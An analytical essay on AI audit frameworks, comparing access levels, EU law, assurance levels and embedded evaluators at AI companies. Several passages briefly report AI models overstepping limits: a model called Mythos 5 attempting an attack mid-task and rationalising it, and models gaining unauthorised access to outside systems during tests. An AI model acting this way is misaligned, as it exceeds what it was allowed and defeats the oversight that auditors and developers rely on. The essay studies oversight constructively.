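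Mökander and colleagues cite Power's book both for the value of an independent auditor and for the claim that audits work best when the auditor and company collaborate. Raji and colleagues give reasons to doubt that independence and collaboration always go together. The hiring-software company Pymetrics helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Raji and colleagues think an audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and faces few consequences.

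But their survey also shows that auditors in every industry they examined get privileged access to information. Nursing home inspectors, for example, read clinical records and interview people, but the regulator sends them and the home does not choose the questions. Such collaboration is compatible with independence. The 2023 paper goes further by proposing that auditors also help providers reduce risks and shape future models. An auditor who has advised on a design will later have to judge that advice. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and independence rules bar them from helping to prepare the statements they audit. A sensible compromise would be to let auditors report faults and discuss their causes, but leave the redesign to the provider or a different adviser.

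The investigation of Mythos 5 came fairly close to this. UK AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each published its own analysis. UK AISI was also investigating a failure of its own test, so it arranged to give the transcripts to METR, a third-party evaluator, for independent review.

An auditor's findings may not lead to any action. Under the 2023 design, the provider decides how to act on a governance report, and nobody is responsible for forcing an unacceptable product off the market. The 2021 paper proposes revoking the licences of both auditor and company when a system fails, but this requires a body that issues licences. Raji and colleagues suggest recording audit results, at least in summary, in a register and repeating audits. Only repeated audits revealed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing adverts after saying it would stop.

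### How much must the auditor see?

Auditors who do not know which applicants belong to which group cannot tell whether a system disadvantages one group. Mökander, Morley and colleagues gave this example in 2021 to show that audits depend on access. In the 2023 paper on auditing large language models, Mökander and colleagues ask for extensive access for governance and model audits, but consider limited access typically sufficient for application audits.

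Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, disagree with the last part. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. An LLM accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so these tests can prove that a failure exists but not that there are none. They also can't show which component produced a result. If a product refuses a harmful request, the refusal may have come from the model or from a separate filter.

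White-box access lets auditors calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability resurfaces, and examine its internal activity. For example, friendly answers in a hundred trial conversations are weak evidence that a model does not pander to users' politics. It would be stronger evidence if a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are still imperfect. They also recommend outside-the-box access, for example to training data, which helps auditors trace a problem to its source.

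Casper and colleagues disagree with Mökander and colleagues only in part, since both groups would give auditors extensive access to the provider's model. Casper and colleagues would not need white-box access to find that the hiring assistant recommends group B at two-thirds of group A's rate. The two groups disagree when an auditor wants to explain that gap, or to assure an employer that the assistant will treat unfamiliar CVs fairly. Casper and colleagues have the better case here, but their standard is hard to meet. The company that built the assistant may have no access to the LLM's internals, so the LLM's provider would have to take part in the audit.

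*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and leaves open when auditors need more. It lists among the advantages of black-box access a guarantee that the results match how the system would behave in practice. The Mythos 5 experiments make that guarantee hard to maintain for tests, although it still holds for records of real use. The experiments also required more than black-box access. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' full reasoning and found Mythos 5 justifying its attacks with arguments they judged invalid.

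Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the model's parameters, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They doubt that many companies will offer such access unless the law requires it. They also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or a regulator to trust a system on false grounds.

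### Risks outside the three layers

Mökander and colleagues concede that their audits do not capture every risk on the list they started from, which has over 20 risks in six areas, though earlier in the paper they describe the audits as "jointly sufficient to identify LLM-related risks". Their example of a risk the audits miss is automation, which threatens the jobs of translators and copywriters. They attribute this problem to the speed of change and to who receives the gains, rather than to a failure of the technology, so they think it needs political reform. They think building less capable models would be worse for society.

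None of the three audits includes a step for estimating job losses, and an auditor looking at one translation product would see little of an effect that many products cause together. Saying that auditors can identify job losses but not remedy them therefore does not reconcile the two statements, and "jointly sufficient" is too strong. The paper better supports its more modest claim that the three layers cover a large part of an LLM's development and use while remaining practical.

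The model audit is also limited because it comes before adaptation, which can change the properties that the auditors measured. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Testing a model without its tools can also miss problems. Mythos 5 attempted its attack during a long task with internet access, and its answers to direct questions gave little warning. A model audit would fit current systems better if auditors repeated it after each substantial round of training and tested the model with the tools it will have. Frequent changes make this expensive, and the 2021 paper had already noted that auditors cannot vouch for future versions.

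Harm can also occur before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, including one with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI had to take a misaligned internal model offline while it built new safeguards. An application audit would not cover such a model, because nobody has built a product on it, and a model audit timed for release could come too late. Governance auditors could help, since the 2023 paper recommends that they review the safeguards on high-risk projects that a provider keeps private. They would need to do so while the company is already using the model.

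Mökander and colleagues warn that the design may not last. Open-source development weakens the case for governance audits and makes it unclear when a model audit should happen, because people keep retraining models and uploading new versions to platforms such as Hugging Face. Personalised models raise a similar problem. If each recruiter's copy of the hiring assistant adapted to that recruiter's past choices, auditors would have to decide how many copies to test, and a good result for one copy might not hold for another.

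## Who has taken up the three-layered approach?

Since 2023, Mökander has extended the approach, other researchers have cited it, and lawmakers and AI companies have introduced checks that resemble it. The citations show at least slight use of the paper, but the lawmakers and companies may not have drawn on it, because many people were calling for outside scrutiny of AI developers in those years.

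### The authors' extension to generative AI

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in the chapter *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, apply the same three layers to systems that produce images, audio or code as well as text. They argue that many risks of LLMs carry over to other generative systems, and that developers increasingly train the leading models on several media anyway. Of the four original authors, only Mökander took part.

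The design barely changes. The list of characteristics for model auditors to test, which the authors call purely illustrative, still includes performance, robustness and information security, but no longer truthfulness. To illustrate information security, they now cite researchers who recovered training images from image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They also consider adding governance audits of the companies that build products, but decide against it to keep the scheme practicable, so in the hiring example nobody would examine how the software company manages itself.

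The chapter's main addition is a fourth limit on auditing, that any fixed procedure will go out of date. It is hard to predict how a highly autonomous system will fail in a changing environment, so a procedure that suits one system may miss the problems of the next. The 2026 tests of Mythos 5 bear this out, but the chapter gives no method for deciding when to revise a procedure.

Mökander and colleagues also leave two questions outside the chapter's scope: who should audit, and how to make companies act on the findings. They do suggest using existing institutions. For example, the bodies that test medical devices could take on application audits of devices that use generative AI. This is more practical than waiting for a new institution, but it only helps in sectors that have such bodies.

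The chapter broadens the design, but neither it nor the 2023 paper reports an audit of a real system. Mökander has since moved into policy work. An undated Knight First Amendment Institute profile, *Jakob Mökander*, lists him as director of science and technology policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change and as a research fellow at Yale. It also mentions an earlier fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation whose staff contributed to both of the works below that cite the 2023 paper.

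### A survey of experts

The first is *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 people between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied. About half worked at AI developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most of the others worked in academia or civil society. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

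| Statement | Answered | Agreed | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models | 51 | 98% | 84% |
| Labs should commission third-party audits of their governance structures | 37 | 86% | 46% |

Fewer people answered the second statement because it was optional. Schuett and colleagues credit the idea of governance audits to the 2023 paper, which shows that it influenced their questionnaire. They based the statement about model audits on AI companies' existing plans, and cite the 2023 paper only as one of several discussions of the subject. They suspect that governance audits got less support because fewer people had heard of them.

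The survey is weak evidence for the three-layered approach in particular. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, had co-written the 2023 paper, and his co-author Hannah Rose Kirk was among the respondents. The researchers admit that they probably favoured experts they knew. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, and a majority of respondents backed 49 of the 50 statements. A respondent could agree that labs should commission a model audit without agreeing on how much the auditor may see or who pays. None of the statements covered third-party audits of products built on the models.

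### A proposal to audit whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and several dozen colleagues, also cites the 2023 paper in a footnote as one of the earlier frameworks it builds on, alongside a framework modelled on financial auditing and work by Raji and colleagues on outside oversight. This is documented use, but it amounts to one footnote, and several of the proposal's main ideas come from elsewhere.

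The proposal covers developers of the most capable models, meaning those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its policies, the law and industry practice. They would examine its models and systems, its governance and its computing hardware. Hardware is not a separate layer in the three-layered approach, but it matters because records of chip use can reveal a large training run that nobody told the auditors about.

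Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this happens:

- The auditors examine a well-behaved flagship model while the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product in use.
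- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of a software agent that carries out long tasks.
- The public service is secure but the stored model is not, so a thief could run it without any safeguards.

This usefully corrects the 2023 design, in which the model audit covers a single LLM at a single stage. Mökander and colleagues link the three audits but do not put anyone in charge of the overall judgement. Brundage and colleagues make a lead auditor responsible for it, even if that auditor hires specialists.

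They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, plus some internal information | Practices that differ from the documents, and undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
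| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They very tentatively estimate the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

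The levels address a weakness in the 2023 paper, which specifies what access each audit needs but not how much confidence a reader should have in the result. For example, someone who heard only that AstraZeneca had passed an independent audit could easily have assumed that the auditors had tested its AI.

A conclusion would also lapse when the facts behind it changed. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for daily changes. This would do much to solve the problem of outdated procedures that Mökander and colleagues raised in 2024, although, according to the proposal, there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

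### What EU law requires

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues complained that the draft of the EU's AI Act provided for neither governance audits nor model audits. The final Act, adopted in 2024, goes some way towards model audits by setting separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most LLMs. These providers must generally document the model, tell downstream developers what they need to know, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

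Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The provider must evaluate such a model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. But the Act lets providers do the evaluation themselves, so it is not yet a model audit as defined in the 2023 paper, which requires external auditors.

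The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers who sign it a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk, on top of their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similarly safe to another that has already been through the process. They can also skip them if they searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

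The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it lets the provider decide who is qualified and choose the evaluator. The Code also asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, which partly meets the demand for continued auditing.

The EU rules are weaker on governance audits. Signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company and check that their procedures work, but they need to involve outsiders in this only where appropriate. A provider could therefore follow the Code without having an external governance audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that regulations more widely generally require companies to have safety policies, but few specify how good these must be.

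The Act's duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when the provider hasn't given enough information. This is the only case in which the EU rules let someone other than the provider choose the evaluator.

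The final Act is thus closer than the draft to what Mökander and colleagues wanted, but this resemblance is not evidence that they influenced it. Statutes do not cite academic papers, and the Act's drafters had plenty of other reasons to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's current access at Anthropic is close to what the 2023 paper required for governance audits. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the main terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.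 Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident inspectors in large banks. However, bank inspectors work for the state, while Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

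These terms affect how much evidence an auditor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early example, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement.

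The company's reason is serious, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development could itself increase risk. But readers must still largely take METR's word for the conclusions. They at least know this, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This arrangement makes more public than the 2023 design, which would usually have kept the whole governance report private. Brundage and colleagues would go further by sending disputes about redactions to arbitration.

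Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Brundage and colleagues recommend strictly separating auditing from consulting, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of funding them.

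OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

Neither arrangement is known to derive from the 2023 paper. Anthropic attributes its own to a commitment it made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The paper may have influenced the arrangements indirectly, since staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which cites it. But one footnote in a work with dozens of authors does not show that anyone had the three layers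 in mind when negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI.

| | Object examined | Access | Timing | Choice of auditor | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layered approach (2023) | Provider, model and selected products | Highest for the provider, a developer's for the model, usually limited for products | Model before release, products continuously | Left open, but must be external | Product results public, governance report usually private |
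| EU Act and Code | Models with systemic risk | Enough to evaluate the model | Before and after release | Provider, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Report to the EU's AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Whole company | Deeper at each assurance level | Regular, after major changes, and continuous | Company, but with safeguards against shopping for a lenient auditor | Full report to the board, summary to the public |
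| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Roughly that of internal risk staff | Ongoing | Anthropic | By METR, with redactions but no veto |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Agreed scope for each assessor | Depends on the agreement | First phase announced in November 2026 | OpenAI | By the assessors, with redactions and possible delays |

### Who audits the products?

The third layer has had much less uptake. *Frontier AI Auditing* excludes companies that only build on other firms' models, and the embedded evaluators work at model developers. If a hiring assistant built on Claude recommended one group of applicants at two-thirds the rate of another, METR might not find out even after years at Anthropic.

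EU law does cover such a product. The final AI Act applies the label "high-risk" mainly to particular uses, including recruitment. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar had written that the Commission classified generative AI as high-risk, though they noted that this interpretation was uncertain. Under the Act, the software company will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and monitor the assistant after release. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. Even then, the company will normally assess its own compliance, without an external auditor.

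New York City has required something closer to an application audit since July 2023. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. The city passed this law in 2021, before the three-layered approach existed, so the 2023 paper did not influence it. The auditor calculates the same ratio of selection rates as in the hiring example. An employer using the assistant from that example would have to publish its ratio of 0.67, but the law sets no minimum.
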